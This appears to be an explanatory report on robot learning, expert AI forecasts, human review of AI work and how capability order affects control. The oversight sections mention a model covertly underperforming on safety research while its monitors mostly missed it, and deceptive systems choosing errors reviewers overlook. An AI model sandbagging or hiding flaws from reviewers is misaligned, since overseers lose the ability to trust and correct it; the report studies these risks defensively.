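| MolmoAct2 | 59% | 54% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 37% | 41% |
| G0.5 | 40% | 16% |

On a two-armed robot, π0.5 reached 94%. So a modest amount of the right data can turn a robot that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. But with the same demonstrations, the models' success rates on the research arm ranged from 16% to 84%. The differences must come from the models' designs, their earlier training or how their developers adapt them to new tasks.

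The demonstrations weren't enough for a humanoid. The models never completed any of the robot's five tasks, although they made some progress.

### What more recordings may not fix

General-purpose AI models can now do some object-handling tasks without any demonstrations of them. In *RoboColosseum*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 11 and 12 percentage points more task progress than the specialized robot models they were compared with. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra controlled eight kinds of real robot without training on any of them. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts, but folded cloth with one of the arms in only 2 of 4 and inserted a plug in none of 11.

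Astra lacked some knowledge that a person could write down. With one pair of robot hands, it failed all three attempts to grasp an object. After people wrote basic grasping instructions for the hands, it succeeded three times out of three.

Slow thinking was a bigger problem. On a humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single attempt at handling an object took over an hour. In a simulated kitchen where time kept passing while it thought, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds later, and by then the egg had charred.

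A smaller, faster model such as π0.5 can take over some of the work from Astra. On a simulated benchmark called RoboDojo, π0.5 alone succeeded 7% of the time, and Astra alone 16%. When π0.5 proposed movements and Astra reviewed them four at a time, they succeeded 26% of the time. This rose to 54% when Astra also studied demonstrations of the tasks beforehand, though that took about seven times as many tokens. Better data and a better way of combining the models both helped.

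### Will scale be enough?

The roboticist Kyle Vedder, who worked on π0.7, expects robots to follow the same path as language models. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he calls robotics "science rich and data poor." He thinks developers already know most of what they need to do, which is to train large models on enormous amounts of human behavior and then improve them with reinforcement learning.

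However, Vedder doesn't think more recordings will be enough without the second step. Models that only imitate people are unreliable, and he considers it impractical for people to correct a robot's mistakes on every new task. Reinforcement learning needs huge numbers of attempts, which would be slow and destructive on real robots. He proposes turning real places into simulations, letting the robot practice there, and bringing what it learns back to the real world.

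World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial version of this, which turns one physical task into many variations for a robot to practice. It might produce the needed variety much faster than people with grippers could. But for handling objects, it will work only if the simulations get contact and friction right, which Goldberg calls an unsolved grand challenge.

Yann LeCun makes a more basic objection, that the methods behind language models don't work for robotics. If he is right, extra data will keep improving robots at familiar tasks without making them dependable in unfamiliar homes. Jonathan Hurst thinks moving like a person is much harder than looking like one, which also suggests that a shortage of recordings isn't the only problem. Goldberg, whose view is somewhere in between, accepts that general models trained on enough data will eventually win,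 but he doubts that investors will wait that long without useful robots in the meantime.

The evidence so far fits Vedder's view better than LeCun's, because general training has clearly reduced how much data a robot needs to learn a new task. But most of that evidence comes from companies testing short tasks they chose themselves. A fairer test would be to run successive versions of one company's model, each trained on more data than the last, through something like *RoboColosseum* without demonstrations. Success on tasks the company didn't choose should climb well above 13% if Vedder is right, but level off far short of what a useful household robot needs if LeCun is right.

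## Which abilities do experts expect AI to surpass last?

AI researchers have mostly expected research and advanced mathematics, the work closest to their own, to be among the last things AI surpasses humans in. They were wrong about mathematics by more than 20 years, and they wrongly expected robots to fold laundry well by about 2021. Because their predicted order has been unreliable, the arguments about what comes last deserve at least as much attention as the predicted dates.

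### What AI researchers predicted

The best-known surveys are by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, and her colleagues. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. They repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another in 2024, but the group doesn't appear to have published the results.

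Researchers estimated when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The date usually quoted is the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance that the task is feasible.

In 2023, researchers expected 33 of 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. Of the other six, only one was physical, installing the wiring in a new house (2040). The rest were intellectual:

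- working out the physical laws of a virtual world (2035)
- replicating a good machine-learning study (2035)
- carrying out and writing up such a study (2042)
- routinely proving theorems that top journals would publish (2045)
- solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (2050)

Researchers in the 2016 survey also expected AI to drive trucks by 2027, work in retail by 2031, write a bestseller by 2049 and work as a surgeon by 2053. They expected their own job, AI research, to take much longer to automate. Those who had studied in Europe estimated 80 years, and those who had studied in North America estimated 124.

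Some respondents in 2023 also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts, media and sports (39). Construction and repair trades didn't make the top five, perhaps because researchers know the hidden difficulties of their own work better than those of plumbing.

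### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues asked some researchers to estimate when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast dates for automating every task and every occupation are always more than 60 years apart, although they should be close because occupations are made of tasks. In 2023, the combined forecasts even put the automation of surgeons' and AI researchers' work later than that of "every task." Grace and colleagues don't know why. Researchers who were asked about occupations had first considered several specific jobs, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have been thinking about when employers would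 use the machines, although the question told them not to.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Researchers' answers put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years away when they named the year, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years.

Survey results may also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. AI Impacts replies that it kept its invitations vague and paid people to take part, and that 15% is a normal response rate for a survey this large. This makes a badly skewed sample less likely, but the answers still depend heavily on the question asked.

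### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a newer project, LEAP, which surveys the same computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public every month. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters took part.

One question described a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops cures for cancer. Experts estimated what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that this scenario fit best. The average estimate was 23%, which *Introducing LEAP* originally reported as the chance that the scenario would happen. The two can differ, because an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The scenario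 also combines several abilities, so the answers don't show which one experts expect AI to surpass humans in last.

The panel is more useful for tracking how its members' views change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier.

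### How the forecasts have turned out

The table compares some of the forecasts with what has happened since. The dates for laundry, running and poker are medians from *Through a Glass Darkly* by Alexander, who calculated them differently from Grace and colleagues.

| Task | Year of survey | Expected | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a famous open math problem | 2023 | 2050 | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician |
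| Carry out and write up a good machine-learning study | 2023 | 2042 | Partly: OpenAI's system does well-defined research tasks that take people a few days |
| Wire a new house | 2023 | 2040 | No public sign of a robot that can |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Driverless taxis crash less often than the average driver in several cities |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 2016 | 2026 | Robots beat world records at up to 1,500 meters on a track |
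| Fold laundry as well as a store employee | 2016 | 2021 | Not reliably |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2019 | Done in 2019 |

A strict judge might not count the Riemann proof, because the task was to solve a problem without further human input. Even so, the researchers expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved a Millennium Prize problem, but the wiring will almost certainly come later.

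Researchers were far too cautious about mathematics and too optimistic about laundry, but their errors don't split neatly between mental and physical tasks. Their date for running looks about right, and they expected AI to beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020, which it still hadn't done when Alexander checked in 2023. Few labs may have seriously tried, so it's hard to tell whether the task was feasible.

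Alexander found that the 2016 forecasts had been too early about as often as too late. The 2022 forecasts were much worse. Researchers expected AI to master poker in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 survey and could do five of the tasks that researchers had expected to take four to ten years. Alexander suspects that many of them gave whatever delay sounded reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of the year in which they were asked.

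He also found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to achieve tasks and the order in which it did. The figure is rough because AI had achieved few of the tasks by then, but a correlation this low is a serious problem for using these surveys to predict which abilities AI will surpass last. Rethink Priorities gave the 2016 task forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% every time.

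### Tasks that people keep for themselves

These surveys don't predict which jobs people will still have. Grace and colleagues told researchers to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being allowed to serve on a jury. A country could require human jurors forever, no matter how good AI became at weighing evidence. People may also prefer a human nurse or priest.

The last human jobs would probably include some that AI had been able to do for decades, because people reserve some work for themselves. If jury service were reserved in this way, a legislature could quickly open it to AI. Changing the law wouldn't be enough for work that AI can't yet do, such as wiring a house, because robots would have to improve first.

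### Skilled physical work in varied places

One view is that, of the tasks AI can't yet do, skilled physical work in unpredictable places will come last. An electrician may have to pull a cable through a wall without seeing inside it, or work around a previous owner's bad repairs. The survey asked about wiring a new house, which is relatively easy. The work must also be reliable, since one damaged wire can start a fire. Current evidence, including the low success rates in *RoboColosseum*, fits this view well.

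But although AI is furthest behind in physical work now, it won't necessarily surpass humans there last. A lot of physical work is easy to check, and AI has tended to master easily checked tasks early. A tester can show within seconds whether a socket works, though it may miss damaged insulation. Once robots have good enough hands and touch sensors, they might improve at wiring much faster than AI improves at work whose results nobody can measure.

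### Open-ended judgment

That possibility supports a second view, that open-ended judgment will be the last ability in which AI surpasses humans. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Some decisions are hard to train AI on because their results take years to appear and no one can see how the alternative would have turned out. Suppose a hospital director opens a new clinic instead of hiring more surgeons. Five years later, the director can see how the clinic is doing but not what the surgeons would have achieved. Even a complete record of such decisions wouldn't show which of them were right.

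However, people have to learn from the same poor evidence. AI only has to make better strategic decisions than they do to surpass them, even if its decisions aren't good. Grace and colleagues cite a long-term study in which crude statistical extrapolation predicted political outcomes more accurately than experts did. People's lead over AI in some kinds of judgment may therefore be smaller than they think.

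Forecasting also gives reason to doubt that human judgment will stay ahead of AI for long. In early 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to the Forecasting Research Institute calling superforecasters "bullish" about AI beating them on ForecastBench. By July, the institute thought AI had probably caught up. Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right. The hospital director never fully does, so it would be harder to tell when AI had overtaken the director, and people might keep believing the director was better long after that.

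### Unevenness without a clear finish

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner argues that AI may keep getting better while remaining bad at important things, so she thinks it is a mistake to extend a trend to its end point and ignore what happens on the way. An event planner, for example, can do most of the job online but may still need to walk through the venue and build relationships with suppliers. AI can already build a relationship with one person by text, but it may take much longer before it can manage a video call full of people with conflicting goals, as an experienced executive does.

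She also points out that some abilities are easy to use on an enormous scale once AI has them, while others remain hard to use even a single time. This unevenness could make AI very disruptive long before it can do everything.

But lasting unevenness doesn't rule out a last crossover. Suppose an AI system is 0.5 standard deviations above the average person at one task and 2.5 above at another. It would beat the average person at both tasks and still score 1.0 on the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues, which is more uneven than Gemini 3 Pro was in their example. Toner accepts that AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things. Her argument is a good reason to care about the order of crossovers and the gaps between them, but she would need a further reason, such as people constantly inventing new tasks, to show that there will never be a last one.

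### Closing the gaps with automated research

The fourth view is that the order will soon hardly matter, because AI will do the research needed to fix its own weaknesses. It could design better robot hands, write more accurate simulations and find ways to learn from fewer demonstrations. The gap between AI's skill at mathematics and its skill at housework might then close in a few years.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports how 299 AI researchers judged the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24% thought the chances were about even, and 47% thought it was unlikely.

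For robots, a lot depends on how much of the work AI could actually speed up. If a robot is T years away at today's pace, a share f of that time can't be shortened, and AI makes everything else s times faster, the wait becomes:

T × [f + (1 − f)/s]

Suppose a robot electrician is ten years away and AI speeds up research tenfold. If 10% of those ten years goes to work AI can't speed up, such as building prototypes and testing whether touch sensors survive months of use, the wait falls to 1.9 years. If the share is 40%, the wait falls only to 4.6 years, and it would still be four years even if AI made the rest of the research instantaneous. Better simulations could reduce this share, which nobody has measured.

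Automated research would probably shorten the robotics lag, perhaps by a lot, but it might not remove it. AI also has to become good enough at research first. If choosing what to investigate is one of the last abilities AI gains, people will still have to make those choices, and that could slow everything else down.

Building enough robots would take longer still. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) argues that AI would first direct human workers and then run robot factories that could double in number about once a year. At that rate, going from 100,000 robots to a billion would take about 13 years, though later doublings might be faster. A robot could therefore match an electrician at wiring a house many years before robots wire most houses.

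## When can people usefully check work they could not do themselves?

People can often check work they couldn't have done themselves, because recognizing a correct result is usually easier than producing one. But checking helps only if reviewers fix more mistakes than they introduce. That gets harder as AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to fix and more correct work that reviewers might wrongly change.

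### Information, skill, time and authority

Oversight is meaningful when the people doing it have the information, skill, time and authority to improve the outcome. For example, a doctor who must approve an AI's reading of an X-ray lacks information if she can't see the X-ray herself. A trainee may lack the skill to read it, and a specialist with 300 X-rays to approve in a morning lacks time. Even a specialist who notices a mistake can't help the patient without the authority to overrule the AI.

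The EU's AI Act requires most of this for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The current text of the main rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them safely. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. When a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this check.

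*Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that Article 26(2) requires organizations that use a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions time for review. A trained reviewer with a stop button and ten seconds per case would seem to meet the specific requirements, though a court might decide that nobody could oversee a system "effectively" at that speed.

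Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with AI suggestions. Doctors who received only correct suggestions scored 84.9% on average. Those who received wrong suggestions in three of the cases scored 73.3%, although every doctor had 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how well the doctors would have done alone. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act puts too much of the burden on developers, because the workplace also affects how much people trust a system.

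None of these oversight rules applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the rules will now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*). The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management (European Parliament Research's *AI Act*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act still demands too much and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real."

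### Redoing and inspecting the work

There are five main ways to check an AI's work: redo it, inspect it, run it through a formal checker, wait for the outcome, or rely on the system's track record.

Someone who can't redo the work can ask another expert or another AI to do it, then compare the answers. If two systems each err independently in 5% of cases, both will be wrong in only 0.25%. But AI systems often share weaknesses, as most did on one spatial question in Google's test, so their agreement can be badly misleading.

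Inspection works best when an expert can follow each step, even one they would never have thought of. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes a new method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. The three computer scientists who published the method credit its main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify the argument carefully and then simplify it.

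Inspectors can also miss errors because they read an explanation of the work instead of the work itself. This caused the reviewing agent in Heumann's project to rebuild a video game to miss many errors. A human reviewer with a long queue and a well-written summary could easily make the same mistake.

### Formal checkers

A formal checker lets people rely on an argument that none of them has read. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are shortcuts for computing the determinant of larger tables, and the companies proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut if a computer may use only addition and multiplication.

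Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean code. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that no human mathematician had checked the proof when the company posted it. OpenAI's proof also has a Lean version, and Aaronson points out that the Lean version certifies correctness well beyond what journals normally demand. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why.

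People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version in Lean, but a different mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would then correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem.

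Checking the statement can take a lot of work. One AI-written proof of a theorem classifying the basic building blocks of finite symmetry depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Lean code can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and by Xena's count, about 38 have Lean code that doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The Lean proof of a major result about how quickly computers can solve logic puzzles gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper (Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*).

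Software can take over some of the remaining checks. A tool described on Reservoir, Lean's package index, confirms that a proof establishes exactly the statement someone supplied and uses only the permitted assumptions. A reader can then check the statement and ignore the proof. The kernel could have a bug, as happened earlier in 2026, but independently written kernels are unlikely to share it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two such kernels accepted the entire proof.

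A formal check also doesn't show what a theorem implies. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the new result leaves open the more famous P versus NP problem, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. For most work, such as a hospital's five-year plan, nobody can write down exactly what a correct answer would be.

### Outcomes and track records

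Hurricane forecasters can't follow every calculation inside an AI weather model, but within a few days they can see where the storm went and measure the forecast's error in kilometers. This is an excellent way to judge a model, but the measurement comes too late for a mayor deciding today whether to evacuate a town.

The mayor can instead rely on the model's track record. According to AFP's November 2026 report *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths up to 30% more accurately five days ahead and was about as accurate as the official forecasts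 on storms' strength.

A good record is much less informative about rare failures. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 300 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a failure.

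Related cases provide less evidence than independent ones. Hundreds of forecasts in a hurricane season may cover only a dozen or two storms, so a model could have an excellent season and still fail on an unusual storm. The record is still useful because forecasts always contain some error to measure. A record is less useful for a system that controls a power station, which may never have failed in the way that matters most.

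### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI gets a share e of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but also wrongly overrules a share f of the AI's correct answers. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduces. Review helps if the total is less than e, which means that ec must be greater than (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives:

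e > f / (c + f)

If the reviewer corrects half of the errors (c = 50%) and wrongly overrules 3% of correct answers (f = 3%), the threshold is 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7%.

| AI's error rate | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| 5.7% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |

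This reviewer greatly improves the results of an AI that makes errors in 20% of cases but worsens those of an AI that makes errors in 2%. Reducing wrongful overrules would lower the threshold above which review helps more than better detection would. Cutting wrongful overrules from 3% to 1% would lower it to 2.0%, while catching every error would lower it only to 2.9%.

Requiring a second reviewer to agree can reduce wrongful overrules. Suppose the second reviewer supports 80% of justified corrections but only 10% of mistaken ones. Then c falls from 50% to 40%, f falls from 3% to 0.3%, and the threshold drops to about 0.7%.

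Reviewers can also concentrate on doubtful cases. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases. It marks a tenth of all cases as uncertain, and these contain three quarters of its errors, so its error rate among them is 15%. If the original reviewer checks only the uncertain cases, the overall error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. If the same person checks every case, the rate rises to 3.9%.

The formula assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong, that the reviewer's corrections are right, and that reviewing takes no time or money. It also treats c and f as fixed, but they will probably change as AI improves. The AI's remaining errors are likely to be subtler, and people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one. They may also overrule the AI less often, but the threshold could still rise. For example, it would rise to 9.1% if c fell to 10% and f to 1%.

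### Unequal stakes and deception

Counting errors is misleading when some are much worse than others. If an uncorrected AI error does M times as much harm as a wrongful overrule, the threshold becomes f/(Mc + f). With M at 100, the original reviewer's threshold drops from 5.7% to 0.06%. Review would then be worthwhile even if the AI were wrong only once in 1,000 cases, although reviewing would increase the total number of errors. For example, a bank might delay a few honest payments to stop one large theft.

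Interrupting an AI can also do more harm than letting it make a mistake. For example, stopping a surgical robot halfway through a cut might do ten times as much harm as an average mistake. In that case M is 0.1, and the threshold is 37.5%.

Deliberate deception is a more serious problem, because the formula treats errors as accidents. A system trying to deceive its reviewers will choose errors they are likely to miss. A reviewer who catches half of ordinary programming mistakes might catch only one in fifty well-hidden security holes, which would put the threshold at 60% if f were still 3%. The system could also behave perfectly until a failure served its purpose, so reviewers would learn little from its past error rate. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it,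 and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

High stakes justify more checking, but not necessarily more of the same kind. If reviewers miss 98% of hidden flaws, asking them to look at every case won't help much. Methods that don't depend on spotting suspicious work are more reliable. For example, a formal proof is sound even if its author meant to mislead, as long as people have checked the statement it proves.

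### Experiments with people and AI

The main evidence on people and AI working together is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

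When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse by 0.54 standard deviations.

Two of the experiments show the difference clearly, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
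| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird experiment, combining people's judgments with the AI's cut the error rate from 27% to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. In the hotel experiment, the error rate rose from 27% to 31%. If people corrected 30% of the AI's errors, they must also have changed about 17% of its correct answers to wrong ones. They were barely better than chance at the task, so they had little basis for deciding when to disagree with the AI.

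These experiments are old, and most used much weaker AI than people have now. They mostly tested decisions in which a person saw the AI's answer and then chose. The few experiments on creating content, such as text or images, gave more promising results.

A large Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening tested a more careful division of work. AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the scans, two read those AI scored as riskiest, and radiologists still decided whom to call back. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Gommers and colleagues report the results for about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026).

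In a screening trial, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI also cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which can mean that a screening missed them, fell by 12%, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, but this could have been chance.

The trial doesn't contradict the meta-analysis. It showed that AI improved radiologists' performance, but it had no group in which AI decided alone, so it could not test whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone.

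### Code review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The company reached its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes.

The number of changes per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the order, automated reviewers were covering more changes than human reviewers did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, as we would expect from skilled people who have run out of time.

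Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and the changes didn't need more fixes afterward. The AI's code may have been good enough to need less human review, and automated reviewers may have caught mistakes. But someone has to notice a problem before a change is undone, so a steady rate could also mean that people were missing more problems. The study can't fully separate these explanations, and slow-growing problems, such as code that nobody at the company understands, might take years to appear.

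A reviewer who silently approves everything at least never spoils correct work. Both c and f are zero, so the error rate is the AI's own. But managers may count this approval as a human check and take more risks because of it.

### Weaker judges and stronger models

Researchers also study whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI with help from another AI. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. Researchers hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. Participants were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after watching a debate between AI systems that had read the story.

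That was a gap in information more than in ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, studied gaps in ability by having stronger and weaker models play four games against each other. They measured general ability in Elo points, the scale used in chess. A player 400 Elo points behind an opponent can expect to win about 9% of the points between them.

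They estimated that with a gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in a game of social deception, 10.0% when the overseer had to find malicious code that the stronger model had hidden, and 9.4% in a war game. So a suitable method can make up for much of a judge's weakness, but even debate would fail nearly half the time. These estimates come from games between AI models, and human judges might do better or worse. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, participants mostly couldn't tell AI's false claims from its true ones, which is a reason for caution about relying on human judges.

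### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The US military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

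AI's role is disputed. Torpey summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on Palantir's AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by November 26.

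Both accounts could be true. Software can work as designed on outdated information while the people using it trust the result too much. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike. Having a human make the final decision isn't enough for meaningful oversight if that person doesn't know the building is a school.

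The pace was also fast, at a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. But planners may have examined many of the targets long before the war, so the pace doesn't show how long anyone spent on this one. More time wouldn't have helped a reviewer who had only the outdated intelligence. Press reports mention ignored warnings, which suggests somebody may have had the right information but not the authority to stop the strike.

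The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new focus on civilian protection at Palantir. An AI check could help if it uses evidence the original process lacked, such as a recent satellite image of a playground. If it relies on the same old records, it will probably approve the same target.

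## How does the order of crossover change what people can control?

As long as AI can't do some part of a job, a person has to do it, and that person can refuse, ask questions or report what they see. The order in which AI surpasses people at different abilities determines which of these chances remain. How much these chances protect anyone depends on whether the workers know what they are helping with, and on who profits from replacing them.

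### Two readings of uneven abilities

Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven abilities could make an AI system either safer or more dangerous. A system without broad competence needs people to help it carry out a complicated plan, which arguably makes loss of control less likely than with a system that is good at everything. But a system could also be superhuman at coding or science and lack the common sense to operate safely, so it might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem," after the clay figure in Jewish folklore that follows orders too literally.

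A missing ability can stop an AI's plan or let it go ahead with worse results, depending on whether the plan requires that ability. An AI that can design a chemical but can't physically mix it has to wait until someone with a laboratory helps. An AI that runs a company's network but lacks common sense can switch off a server without realizing that a clinic depends on it.

Even a gap in an AI's abilities that keeps it from carrying out a harmful plan alone gives little protection against misuse, because a person can fill the gap. Suppose the plan takes four abilities, and the AI succeeds 99% of the time at three of them and 5% of the time at the fourth. Working alone, it completes the plan 4.9% of the time (0.99³ × 0.05). If a criminal who never fails at the fourth part does it instead, they complete the plan 97% of the time.

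Morris and colleagues also treat improvement in a system's weakest abilities as a warning sign, because a serious attack usually combines reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. This is plausible, but they have no data linking unevenness to actual harm and call for studies of that link.

### Four orders of crossover

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that early changes matter partly because they affect who has power and what tools people have when later changes arrive. The table compares four possible orders. The first three can overlap, and at the end of 2026 there are signs of all three.

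| Order | Checks that survive | What fails first | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking before physical work | Control of power, chips, laboratories and repairs | Expert review of AI's plans | AI agents hire people with no named person responsible |
| Persuasion before sound judgment | Formal proofs, measured outcomes, fixed limits | Approval by anyone the AI can talk to | People follow AI advice more, but their decisions don't improve |
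| AI research before the evaluation of AI | Control of computing power and releases | Safety tests of new models | New models arrive before testers finish with the old ones |
| All at about the same time | Legal rights and stop mechanisms set up beforehand | Dependence on human labor | The weakest abilities improve quickly in every field |

### Thinking before physical work

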